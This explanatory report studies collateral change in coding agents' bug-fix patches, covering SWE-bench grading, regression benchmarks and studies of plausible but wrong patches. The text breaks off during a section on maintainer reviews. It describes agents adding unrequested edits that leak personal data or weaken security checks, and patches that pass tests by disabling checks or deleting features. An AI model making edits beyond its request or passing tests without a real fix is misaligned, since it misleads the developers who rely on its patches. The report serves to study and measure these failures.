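# How coding agents should limit collateral change when fixing a reported bug

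## What a coding agent changes when it fixes a bug

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands in it, with little or no human help. Developers use these agents to write new features, reorganise old code and fix bugs that users report. A bug report asks for one specific problem to be fixed, but the agent may also rewrite working code, alter behaviour that nobody complained about, or open a security hole. Collateral change is any change to code, behaviour or environment that the reporter did not ask for and the fix does not need.

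### From bug report to patch

The agent starts with a bug report and a repository, which holds the project's code and its history. On GitHub, a code-hosting site, users file bug reports as "issues". *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on training models for this kind of work, also includes an oracle in its definition of a task. The oracle determines whether a state of the program is acceptable. It is usually a test suite, a set of small programs that each call part of the code and compare the result with the right answer.

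A language model only produces text. The program that makes it an agent, by giving it tools, files and instructions, is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, a list of tools and standing instructions. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model writes a final message instead. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same loop and gives a typical sequence for fixing failing tests, in which the agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again.

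Earlier repair programs had less freedom than coding agents. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) describes how they developed. The early system GenProg searched possible edits with a genetic algorithm, guided by test results. Later systems had a language model write the patch, first for a given piece of faulty code and then inside a fixed pipeline that located the fault, wrote a patch and validated it. In an agent, the model itself chooses each next step, and *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) uses this difference to distinguish agents from older designs.

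*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) gives an invented example of what such a run can leave behind. In it, a Python function, `parse_date`, turns text into a date. A user reports that calling it with empty text, `parse_date("")`, raises an error when it should return `None`, Python's way of representing "no value". The developers' own fix adds two lines.

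The agent reads the function and the code around it, then writes a short script that calls `parse_date("")` and gets the same error the user got. While trying out fixes, it adds a type guard at the top of the function to check that the value is text, and a line that writes the value to a debug log. It then adds the actual fix, a check for empty text. Finally, it gives a local variable a clearer name, deletes its script, runs the tests and reports that it has finished. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) divides real runs into much the same phases (diagnosis, reproduction, hypothesis and plan, implementation, verification), with a failed verification starting the cycle over.

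At the end the agent submits a patch: the set of line changes that turns the old files into the new ones. Programmers also call it a diff, after the tool `diff`, which, as GNU's *Comparing and Merging Files* explains, compares two files line by line and reports each group of lines that differ. A minus sign marks a line that the patch removes and a plus sign a line that it adds. For an ordinary version of `parse_date`, the agent's patch might look like this:

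```diff
 def parse_date(value):
     """Read a date such as 2026-12-05 or 2026/12/05."""
+    if not isinstance(value, str):
+        return None
     value = value.strip()
     value = value.replace("/", "-")
+    if value == "":
+        return None
     if value.endswith("Z"):
         value = value[:-1]
-    p = value.split("-")
-    year, month, day = int(p[0]), int(p[1]), int(p[2])
+    parts = value.split("-")
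+    year, month, day = int(parts[0]), int(parts[1]), int(parts[2])
     if year < 100:
         year += 2000
+    log.debug("parse_date read %r", value)
     return date(year, month, day)
```

The changes, from top to bottom, are the type guard, the fix, the new variable name and the debug log. Each is a unit, a contiguous block of changed lines that you can revert on its own. Goel and colleagues merge two blocks separated by at most one unchanged line and count a new or deleted file as a single unit.

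A patch shows only the difference between the files' original and final states, so it doesn't show the script that the agent wrote and then deleted. It also wouldn't show changes outside the files, such as an installed package or an altered database row. These changes are harder to undo, too. According to Anthropic, Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it and can restore it later, but it can't do this for actions on databases and other remote systems.

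### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of the research on agents' patches relies on *SWE-bench* or benchmarks derived from it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes, in twelve popular open-source Python projects. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then split each one into two patches. Changes to files with words like "tests" in their path became the test patch, and the remaining changes became the developer patch, which serves as the reference solution.

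The researchers ran the tests before and after applying the developer patch and sorted them by outcome. FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the patch and passed after it, so they check that the bug is fixed. PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both times, so they check that other things still work. The researchers dropped candidate tasks with no FAIL_TO_PASS test, which left 2,294. OpenAI later had professional developers screen a large sample of these tasks for unclear issues and unfair tests. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents 500 tasks that passed this screening.

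An agent that attempts a task gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not get the developer patch or the tests that came with it. Once it has submitted its own patch, grading goes as follows:

1. Reset the repository to its old state and install the program.
2. Apply the test patch, then the agent's patch.
3. Run the test files and record which tests pass.
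4. Count the task as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. A test that is missing from the results counts as a failure.

An agent gets no partial credit on a task. Its resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves, and this is the number usually given in leaderboards and model announcements.

One of the real tasks that OpenAI shows is about as small as the date example. In SymPy, an algebra library, the call `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` crashed, and the FAIL_TO_PASS test checks that the same call now returns the right expression. For `parse_date`, the FAIL_TO_PASS test checks that `parse_date("")` returns `None`, and a PASS_TO_PASS test might check that `parse_date("2026-12-05")` still returns the fifth of December. PASS_TO_PASS tests are meant to catch regressions, where something that worked before a change no longer works after it. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*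 (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) lists bug fixes among the changes that cause regressions.

The grade depends only on test results, not on the patch's length or its resemblance to the developer patch, so the agent's four units and the developers' two lines get the same grade. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the benchmark runs only the tests in files that the test patch touches. If the type guard broke something in a part of the project those tests don't cover, the task could still count as resolved. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct, and "resolved" on SWE-bench means plausible in this sense.

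OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the 500-task version of the benchmark because some tests reject correct fixes and models have seen some of the solutions in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which also requires patches to pass new tests without breaking existing functionality, but later withdrew the recommendation because so many of that benchmark's tasks were faulty (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). These are mostly objections to ranking models by resolve rate. The tests can still be used to study collateral change, since anyone can remove one edit from a patch and rerun them.

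### Four questions about one edit

The date example shows that it is too coarse to divide a patch into "the fix" and "the rest" and treat the rest as the problem. Suppose the code that checks access keys uses `parse_date` to read each key's expiry date, and skips the expiry check when the date is `None` because the project has a few permanent keys. Suppose also that another part of the program uses `parse_date` to read dates of birth from a form.

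| Unit | Does the task's test fail without it? | Does it change behaviour? | Did anyone ask for it? | Does it weaken a security property? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: a key with a blank expiry date now works for ever |
| Type guard | No | Yes | No | Yes: so does a key whose expiry date is not text |
| New variable name | No | No | No | No |
| Debug log | No | Only in the log | No | Yes: dates of birth end up in log files |

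To test whether the patch needs an edit, one can revert that unit, run the tests, and see whether the oracle now rejects the program. Of the patch's four units, only the fix causes a rejection when reverted, so the patch's necessity precision is one in four. The result depends on the oracle, though. Suppose the user had written that empty *or missing* dates should give `None`. A missing date may well reach the function as `None` instead of empty text, and without the type guard `parse_date(None)` crashes. The user would then have asked for the guard's effect, but the task's test would still pass without the guard because it only tries empty text.

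An edit that the fix doesn't need may still change the program's behaviour. The guard isn't needed to pass the test, but it changes what happens when a programmer mistakenly passes a number instead of text. `parse_date(20261205)` used to raise an error and now returns `None`, so the programmer no longer gets a warning. The new variable name doesn't change the result for any input. The debug log is harder to classify. The function returns what it did before, but the program also writes an extra line, so whether its behaviour has changed depends on whether one looks only at return values or also at log output.

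Even the fix does slightly more than the user described. The function strips spaces before it checks for empty text, so a value of three spaces, which used to raise an error, now also gives `None`. The user would probably want this change but never mentioned it. Reverting whole units cannot expose it, because it is inside the one unit that the test requires.

Working out what the user asked for requires reading the request, and running tests can't settle it. Scope is what the request authorises the agent to change or do. It can come from more than the bug report. Claude Code, for instance, also reads a file of project instructions and conventions that the developers keep in the repository. If that file tells agents to replace one-letter variable names in any function they edit, the new name is within scope. Without that instruction, the identical edit is tidying that a reviewer has to read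 for no reason.

Security needs its own column because a security property, such as no access without permission, must hold on every input. A test suite tries only particular inputs, so passing it is limited evidence that the property holds. Here three of the four units cause damage, and the fix is arguably the worst of them. Before the patch, a key with a blank expiry date caused an error and the program rejected the key. After the patch, `parse_date` returns `None`, the key check treats the key as permanent, and the holder has access indefinitely. The user asked for this edit, the test requires it, and the developers' own two lines would do the same harm.

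So an agent that stripped its patch down to the one necessary unit would remove the leaking log and the overly forgiving type guard, but it would still leave the hole in the key check. Closing that hole requires another edit, in a different file, to make the key check reject a blank expiry date. Like the type guard, that edit is unrequested, changes behaviour, and isn't needed to pass the task's test.

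## Regressions: when a fix breaks something that worked

The type guard in the date example made `parse_date(20261205)` return `None` instead of raising an error. If another part of the program caught that error and asked the user to correct the date, that part no longer works, so the guard caused a regression. Researchers mostly look for regressions by running the same tests before and after a patch and counting the tests that go from passing to failing. This method misses any break that no test covers.

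Benchmarks that check for regressions have to exclude tests that a correct fix would break. Suppose an old test checks that `parse_date("")` raises an error, and the user asks for a fix that makes it stop raising one. Breaking that test shouldn't count as a regression. SWE-bench avoids this problem by including in PASS_TO_PASS only tests that pass both before and after the developer's patch.

### Three ways to count

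A study can use the same test results to report the share of previously passing tests that the patches broke (the test share), the share of patches that broke at least one test (the patch share), or the share of long task sequences in which at least one patch broke a test (the sequence share).

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, each for a different project with 1,000 passing tests, and ten of the patches break one test each. The share of tests broken is 0.01% (10 of 100,000), and the share of patches that break a test is 10%. If one of the other 90 patches instead leaves a syntax error in a file that much of its project imports, causing 300 tests to fail, the share of tests broken rises 31-fold to 0.31%, while the share of patches that break a test rises to 11%.

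Which number matters more depends on the concern. A developer who sees 300 tests fail will usually find the stray bracket within minutes, but the ten single failures are ten separate problems to trace. The test share also depends on how developers write tests, since some check a behaviour with one test and others split it into fifty. The patch share depends less on these habits, but it counts a patch that stops the program from starting the same as one that gets a rounding rule wrong.

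The share of sequences with at least one break grows with sequence length. If each patch independently has a 2% chance of breaking something, a sequence of 20 patches has about a 33% chance of at least one break (1 − 0.98²⁰). The share also depends on whether the breaks cluster in the same sequences. If we split the invented agent's 100 patches into five sequences of 20, its eleven bad patches could all fall in one sequence (a share of 20%) or be spread over all five (100%).

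### How often human fixes go wrong

Developers also break things when they fix bugs. Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. They found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected users. For concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with one another, the figure was 39%.

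This rate may include human fixes that left the original bug partly unfixed, as well as those that caused new bugs. An estimate by Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, is closer to a regression rate. He estimates that roughly 7% of repairs contain a new defect, and that the figure has gone above 20% in very complex, badly structured programs. *Incorrect bug fixes*, a 2011 blog post, quotes this estimate but gives no data behind it, so it is weaker evidence than the operating-system study. The post also reports that almost half of the incorrect fixes in that study were serious, meaning that they could cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems.

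According to Yin and colleagues, the people who wrote and reviewed the bad fixes usually didn't know the code well enough. In 27% of cases, the developer had never touched the files before. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of correct fixes that came from newcomers, but the explanation is plausible. It matters for agents because they often start a task with no memory of earlier work on the project.

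*An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues) describes cases where the commit that fixes one regression introduces a second, and the fix for the second may cause another.

None of these figures can serve as a pass mark for agents. The human figures count faults that users found after the fixes had passed review and been released, so they leave out any test that a developer broke and repaired before then. The agent studies grade each patch as soon as the agent submits it, using tests alone, whereas users can run into faults that no test would have caught.

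### Breaks within a single patch

Only one of the five agent studies discussed here consists of bug fixes, and it is also the oldest. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents on 404 real bugs in Java and Python programs, each of which needed coordinated edits in at least two separate places. The agents produced patches that passed all available tests for between 27% (Qwen Code) and 93% (Claude Code) of the bugs.

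To capture side effects, the researchers defined a measure they call regression reduction:

regression reduction = failing tests before the patch − failing tests after it

A negative value means the program fails more tests than before the agent edited it. Claude Code and Codex had positive averages, while the weaker agents often introduced new failures. The researchers say repairs failed mainly when agents edited too much without checking the result or explored the code at length without acting.

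This is a rather blunt measure of regressions because it is a net figure. A patch that fixes five failing tests and breaks four others scores +1, the same as a patch that fixes one and breaks none. The average also leaves out patches that don't compile, which are about the worst regressions possible because the program can't pass any test.

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) measures how often agents' patches break existing tests, using 199 tasks in one project, Scorch, a library that compiles calculations on large arrays of numbers into fast machine code. Of these tasks, 194 ask for a new feature and five ask for existing code to be reorganised without changing its behaviour, so none is a bug fix. The researchers ran the project's entire test suite after each patch, which SWE-bench doesn't do. The share of patches that broke at least one existing test ranged from 16.1% for the best of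 seven agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, to 45.2% for the worst, OpenHands with the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder.

The set-up helps to explain these high rates. Many of the tasks require changes to compiler code that almost every operation passes through, so a small mistake can break many tests. The patches were also long, with half of Claude Opus 4.7's successful ones changing more than about 800 lines. Every task description also told the agent not to run the test suite. The researchers didn't enforce this, and Claude Opus 4.7 ran tests in 33 of its 129 successful runs, but an agent that followed the instruction couldn't use tests to find regressions. The rates are therefore probably higher than the same agents would produce in ordinary use, where they would normally run the tests.

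The agents wrote tests for their new features, but these gave limited warning of regressions. In 19 of the failed runs by Codex with GPT-5.5, all of the agent's own tests passed but an older test broke.

### Breaks over a long run of requests

A developer who relies on an agent for months cares less about any single patch than about whether the project still works at the end. Three benchmarks from 2026 test this by having the agent build on its own earlier code.

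*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 stretches of history from 68 Python projects, each covering 233 days and 71 commits on average. Agents start with the code from the beginning of a stretch and have up to 20 rounds to try to match the behaviour of the code at the end. In each round, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent implements them. Each task mixes whatever kinds of work the real developers did in that period, with at least 500 changed lines of source code.

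The researchers report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no round broke a passing test. Most of the 20 models scored below 0.25, so they broke at least one passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, scored above 0.5. The researchers also suggest that regressions become more frequent but smaller as the rounds go on. The evidence is thin, since regressions became more frequent for only 12 of the 20 models and smaller for only 11.

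These models are now several generations old. The most recent large measurement comes from Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, which introduces a benchmark called BOBA-Bench. It consists of 280 chains from 140 Python projects, and each chain has 20 requests that together rebuild a stretch of the project's history. A chain runs like this:

1. The agent receives one request in a fresh conversation, along with the code as the previous request left it. Language models wrote the requests from tests that the developers had added, and the agent never sees those tests.
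2. The agent edits the code, runs whatever checks it likes and submits.
3. A grader runs the hidden tests on both the code the agent received and the code it submitted. A test that passed on the first and doesn't pass on the second is a regression. Deleting or renaming the test doesn't help, because a missing test counts as a failure.
4. The next request follows whatever the result, and the agent hears nothing about how it did.

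The grader drops tests that the developers' own later changes made obsolete, for the same reason that the old `parse_date("")` test shouldn't count.

Ten models attempted every chain eight times. They completed 51% of the chains on average, from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. A chain counted as completed if the final code passed all the hidden tests. The agent got through all 20 requests without missing one or breaking a passing test along the way in only 39% of attempts. The sequence share of regressions, which includes breaks that the agent later repaired, ranged from 22.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 42.8% for Kimi K3.

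In the same data, the share of patches that broke something is much smaller than the share of chains. Cuadron and Gupta graded 55,545 requests in the first attempts, and the patches for 1,403 of them (2.5%) broke a passing test, while about 35% of the chains contained a break. If breaks occurred at random, a 2.5% rate over 20 requests would put at least one in 40% of the chains, so they cluster slightly. Either figure would be fair to report, but they give very different impressions of the agents.

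Most of the regressions damaged the agent's own recent work. A judge model sorted the failures by cause, and 1,251 of those it labelled as regressions broke a test that had previously passed. In 1,111 of these, the broken tests came from an earlier request in the same chain. In only 126 were the project's original tests the only ones affected. Cuadron and Gupta describe a case in which GPT-5.6 was asked to make some decorators (Python wrappers that modify a function) stackable. The agent checked the project's history for older behaviour it should preserve and found that the decorators had appeared only in the latest commit. It concluded that nobody depended on them yet and redesigned them. But that commit was its own work on request 8, and two of request 8's tests then failed.

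The agent asked the right question and drew a reasonable conclusion from what it could see, but it couldn't see the earlier request or its tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers left the tests of earlier requests in the repository, and two models succeeded at the next request 4 to 5 percentage points more often. Some of that gain may have come from names and conventions that the tests revealed, so it doesn't cleanly measure how well the tests prevent regressions.

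*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Ten agents built 73 features in four programming languages, with two to ten stages per feature. Each feature was built in a single conversation, so the agent could look back at what it had been asked to do. At the end, the researchers tested both the finished feature and the project's older behaviour. They call regressions uncommon and report a "pure regression rate" of 3.3%.

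The denominator accounts for much of this. The pure regression rate is the share of runs with a working new feature that fail older tests. Most runs didn't produce a working feature, so the published rates imply about seven pure regressions out of 215 runs. Across all 730 runs, 11.1%, or about 81, failed older tests. The pure rate therefore leaves out roughly nine in ten of the runs that failed older tests, because the new feature was also faulty in those runs.

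There is a good case for the narrower measure, because a reviewer would probably reject a patch whose main feature fails, and the dangerous patch is one that works but quietly breaks something else. But the measure is a poor guide to how often agents break things, and it doesn't cover damage to the feature's own earlier stages, where BOBA-Bench found most of its regressions. Wang and colleagues report this damage separately. Among the runs in which every stage passed its own tests for new behaviour on completion, 7.3% failed the equivalent tests for the whole feature at the end.

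### Comparing studies and model generations

The table sets out the regression rates of the Claude Opus and OpenAI models in TensorBench and BOBA-Bench.

| Model | Patches that broke a test (Yan and Kjolstad) | 20-request chains with a break (Cuadron and Gupta) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 28.1% |
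| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 28.1% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.7% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | – | 42.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 35.1% |
| GPT-6.1 | – | 37.8% |

The 42.4% figure for Claude Opus 4.8 uses twenty patches as its unit, while the 16.1% figure for the model before it uses one, and no model appears in both columns to link them. The figures therefore don't show that Opus 4.8 was nearly three times as destructive.

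Even when everything is converted to patches, BOBA-Bench's rate of 2.5% per request is far below the lowest rate on TensorBench. The difference can't be attributed to better models alone, because the tasks differ so much. The developers' patch for a typical BOBA-Bench request changes 73 lines, while Claude Opus 4.7's patches to Scorch change about 800. The BOBA-Bench agents could also run the project's tests.

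The harness also affects how often agents cause regressions. On a subset of 58 chains, the model GLM-5.3-Flash broke a passing test in 26% of them with the simple harness that Cuadron and Gupta used throughout, and in 36% to 62% with three harnesses that offer more tools. When the researchers told agents that a request had failed and allowed one repair, more chains were completed, but the share with a regression rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

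For this report, the most important difference is between adding features and fixing bugs. BOBA-Bench includes both, but in 62% of its requests the developers' patch adds a new function or class. Bug fixes tend to be much smaller. In the 500-task version of SWE-bench, Cuadron and Gupta measured a median developer patch of seven changed lines. A shorter patch gives an agent fewer opportunities to break something, so I can't assume that any of the rates above hold for bug fixes.

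Comparisons within each column are fair, though, and they show that the Claude Opus models have clearly improved. In BOBA-Bench their rate fell from 42.4% to 22.9% between the May and September 2026 releases, a drop too large to be chance. On TensorBench it fell by 11 points from one version to the next. The trend for the OpenAI models is less clear. GPT-5.4 broke existing tests more often than GPT-5.3-Codex did, even though it passed slightly more tasks. GPT-5.5 did better than both, but it beat GPT-5.3-Codex by only nine patches out of 199. In BOBA-Bench the margins of error of the three OpenAI models overlap.

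Claude Fable 5's results, like GPT-5.4's, suggest that ability and care don't always increase together. It completed 51.5% of the BOBA-Bench chains, compared with 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, yet the two broke passing tests about equally often (in 40.5% and 42.4% of chains). A rising resolve rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped breaking things. A falling regression rate wouldn't show whether the remaining breaks came from necessary edits that went wrong or from unnecessary edits, because it counts both the same way.

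## Changes in behaviour that no test covers

The regression rates above leave out any break that no test detects. For instance, if no test in the project calls `parse_date` with a number, every test still passes after the agent adds the type guard.

More tests would help, but no suite can cover every input. A test can also run code without checking what it does. Suppose a test loads the date-of-birth form and checks only that the page appears. The test runs `parse_date` but would still pass if the function returned the wrong year.

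A patch that passes the available tests is therefore only plausible. To be correct, it must make the program behave as intended on every input the program is meant to handle. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that the strength of a pass as evidence of correctness depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether the answers they expect are right, and the environment they run in. A correct patch can also fail the tests. For example, a test that requires the developers' exact error message will reject a good fix that words the message differently.

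### Hyrum's law

Users may depend on a behaviour even if no test covers it. According to Hyrum's law, as stated in Google's book *Software Engineering at Google*, if an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the documentation promises.

The book's example is the hash set, a collection that returns its elements in no guaranteed order. Programmers write code that relies on the order anyway. Some languages shuffle the order to prevent this, but some code uses the shuffling as a crude source of random numbers, and removing it would break that code.

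*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of research on updates that break other programs, notes that a bug fix can also break programs that depend on the old behaviour. Suppose a script calls `parse_date` on each row of a spreadsheet and skips any row that raises an error. Once empty text gives `None`, the script no longer skips the rows without a date. The fix the user asked for causes that problem, and the type guard creates the same kind of risk for a change that nobody requested. The review also describes library maintainers who broke other people's programs by changing how a method treats normal input, to make it more reasonable. An agent that tries to improve a function while repairing it does much the same thing.

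*Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites two studies of how much programs depend on such details. In one, changed default values in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, affected 35% of the programs analysed. In the other, on npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, behaviour changes made up 68.1% of the breaking changes that maintainers had marked. These figures are for releases of shared libraries, so they don't give a rate for agents' patches, most of which change code with far fewer users.

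Agents should treat Hyrum's law as a reason to leave behaviour alone unless the fix needs it to change. It doesn't work as a rule, because taken literally it would forbid almost any patch. Even the debug line could break something, since somebody may have a script that reads the log file.

### Repairs that deleted the feature

GenProg, an early system that searched for edits with a genetic algorithm, made the gap between plausible and correct patches a central problem in program repair. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the tests on 414 of its patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

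Only 110 of GenProg's 414 patches were plausible, meaning that they gave the right result on every test input. GenProg had accepted the other 304 because of faults in the test set-up. For example, many test scripts checked that the program exited without signalling an error but did not check its output. Five of the plausible patches were correct, and they fixed two of the 105 bugs.

The researchers found that 104 of the 110 plausible patches were equivalent to a single deletion. They removed a statement or block, or added a `return` or `exit` that stopped later code from running. Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, so deleting the feature made that test pass without making any others fail. In libtiff, an image library, a faulty check for numbers too large to store was rejecting input it should have accepted. GenProg's patches removed the check, which reopened a security vulnerability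 that let a remote attacker run code. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary tasks such as decompressing files.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality. It deletes a statement or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early, and it accepts any such edit that passes the tests. They compared it with GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE.

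| System | Bugs attempted | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the systems that were meant to repair code. Its three correct patches show that deletion is sometimes the right fix, so removing code is not enough reason to reject a patch.

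The verdicts in this study are unusually well supported, because the researchers wrote a new test to expose the fault in each wrong patch they analysed, and they say the right behaviour was clear for all of these bugs. When they repaired the test set-up, added the new tests and ran GenProg again, it produced 13 more patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none.

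### Tests that the repair tool never saw

Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), measured the same problem with a second set of tests. They collected 998 buggy programs that students submitted in an introductory C course. Each of the six assignments had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, to exercise every branch of the instructor's solution. They gave the instructor's tests to GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, then ran the other suite on each patch that passed.

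The median patch from each tool passed 75% of these held-out tests, and the average was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair. When a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, the tools were at least as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. A mature project with one reported bug is similar in that it already passes most of its tests, although the programs studied were only about 20 lines long.

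In one example, GenProg worked from the generated suite instead. Students had to write a function that returns the median of three numbers, and one student's version failed one of the six generated tests, which checks the median of 2, 0 and 1. GenProg's patch made the function return the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first, unless an earlier condition applies. This gives the right answer for 2, 0 and 1, and no other test in the suite has a second number smaller than the first, so all six passed. But for 6, 2 and 8, the patched function returns 8, whereas the student's version correctly returned 6.

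GenProg normally trims from its patches any edits that the tests don't require. Smith and colleagues compared trimmed and untrimmed patches and found no significant difference in how many held-out tests each passed. So a patch can be as small as the tests allow and still damage behaviour the tests don't cover. The students' own fixes had the same weakness and did not do significantly better than the tools' patches on the held-out tests.

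These results don't transfer directly to coding agents. GenProg tried edits until the tests passed and had no other description of the bug, so deleting code was an easy way to pass them. An agent on SWE-bench reads the user's report and doesn't see the tests that will grade it.

### Agents' patches compared with the developers' patches

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 plausible patches from three agents on the 500-task version of SWE-bench. They first ran each project's whole test suite, not just the test files that the benchmark uses. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the developer patch passed, so the projects' own tests could have caught these regressions.

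The researchers built a tool called PatchDiff to find differences that the existing tests missed. It looks for functions that the developers' tests call and that lead to the changed code. It then gives a language model both the agent's patch and the developer patch, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It runs each new test 20 times with each patch to discard tests whose results vary by chance.

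PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the plausible patches. Running all the developers' tests would have missed about four in five of these patches.

A patch can differ from the developers' patch and still be correct. The developers may have changed something unrelated to the bug, or the new test may use an input for which the program has no defined behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore checked a sample of 77 differing patches against the issues, the test results and the developers' code. They counted a patch as correct if it met the issue's requirements without introducing errors. They judged 22 patches wrong and four correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify which behaviour the user wanted.

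One of the undecided patches fixed a crash in Matplotlib, a plotting library, that occurred when users saved a figure object to a file. After the agent's fix, a reloaded figure has no canvas (the object it is drawn on), whereas the canvas is still available after the developers' fix. The bug reporter asked only for the crash to stop.

From the sample, the researchers estimate that 11.0% of all the plausible patches were wrong, counting every undecided patch as correct. Counting them all as wrong would raise the figure to about 31%, so the unclear requirements affect the estimate more than any sampling error does.

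Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. In SymPy, the algebra library, creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when the coordinates were ordinary numbers. The agent made the program skip the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let the program accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. The developers repaired the check instead. The agent's patch resembles GenProg's patch to libtiff, since both remove a false error by disabling the check that raises it.

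In 21 of the 77 sampled cases, the difference came from an extra behavioural change that the developer patch did not make. Thirteen of these changes handled additional situations, such as special inputs, much as the type guard does, and eight altered the program's logic. The difference came from something the agent left out in only four cases. These agents therefore added behaviour more often than they omitted it, at least among the differences that PatchDiff could detect.

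Extra changes caused eight of the 22 wrong patches. In one patch for the web framework Django, the agent fixed the faulty line but also repeated a neighbouring line, which put duplicate entries in a list. Wang and colleagues suggest treating additional changes as a warning sign. Of the 21 patches whose difference came from an extra change, eight (38%) were wrong and the rest were correct or undecided. Of the other 56 patches, 14 (25%) were wrong. With so few patches, this gap could easily be due to chance.

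### Adding tests to the benchmark

Another approach is to strengthen the benchmark's tests and regrade the old patches. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write extra tests for two subsets of SWE-bench. When an agent's patch and the developer patch gave different results, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and agreed on whether the original tests had been too weak. The team found 36 tasks with insufficient tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passing, although they found some of these patches by repairing the program that reads the test logs.

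In the 500-task version, the extra tests rejected 15.7% of the passing patches on the 26 affected tasks. These tasks were already known to have weak tests, so the rate can't be generalised to the whole benchmark. Not all the rejected patches are examples of collateral change. In one task, seaborn, another plotting library, has to fit a curve when some data points are missing. The original test removes values from both the x and y columns. An agent's patch passed it but raised an error when values were missing from only one column. The patch was an incomplete fix, but it didn't break anything that had worked before.

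A larger follow-up, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), reports a higher rate. A model wrote subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents (19.8%). The top agent's resolve rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

This rate depends heavily on treating the developer patch as the standard. To avoid rejecting valid alternatives, the researchers had models find and loosen tests that were too specific, such as those that required a fixed error message. Three models also voted on whether each invented patch was equivalent to the developers'. But one of their examples shows how hard it is to tell a wrong patch from a valid alternative. A Django issue asks for a different way of passing a password to a database program. The developer patch converts the password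 to text first, and 25 agent patches don't, so they fail if the password is a number. *SWE-ABS* counts all 25 as wrong, even though the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. Wang and colleagues might have put some of these patches in their undecided group.

An older manual check gives a figure closer to theirs. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that researchers read 251 patches from a single agent running GPT-4 and found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed the tests. None of these percentages measures collateral change alone, since each includes incomplete fixes.

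### What maintainers reject

A project's maintainers know about requirements that appear in neither the issue nor the tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in March 2026 in which four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 agent patches for SWE-bench tasks. Nearly all these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and were not told which patches came from agents.

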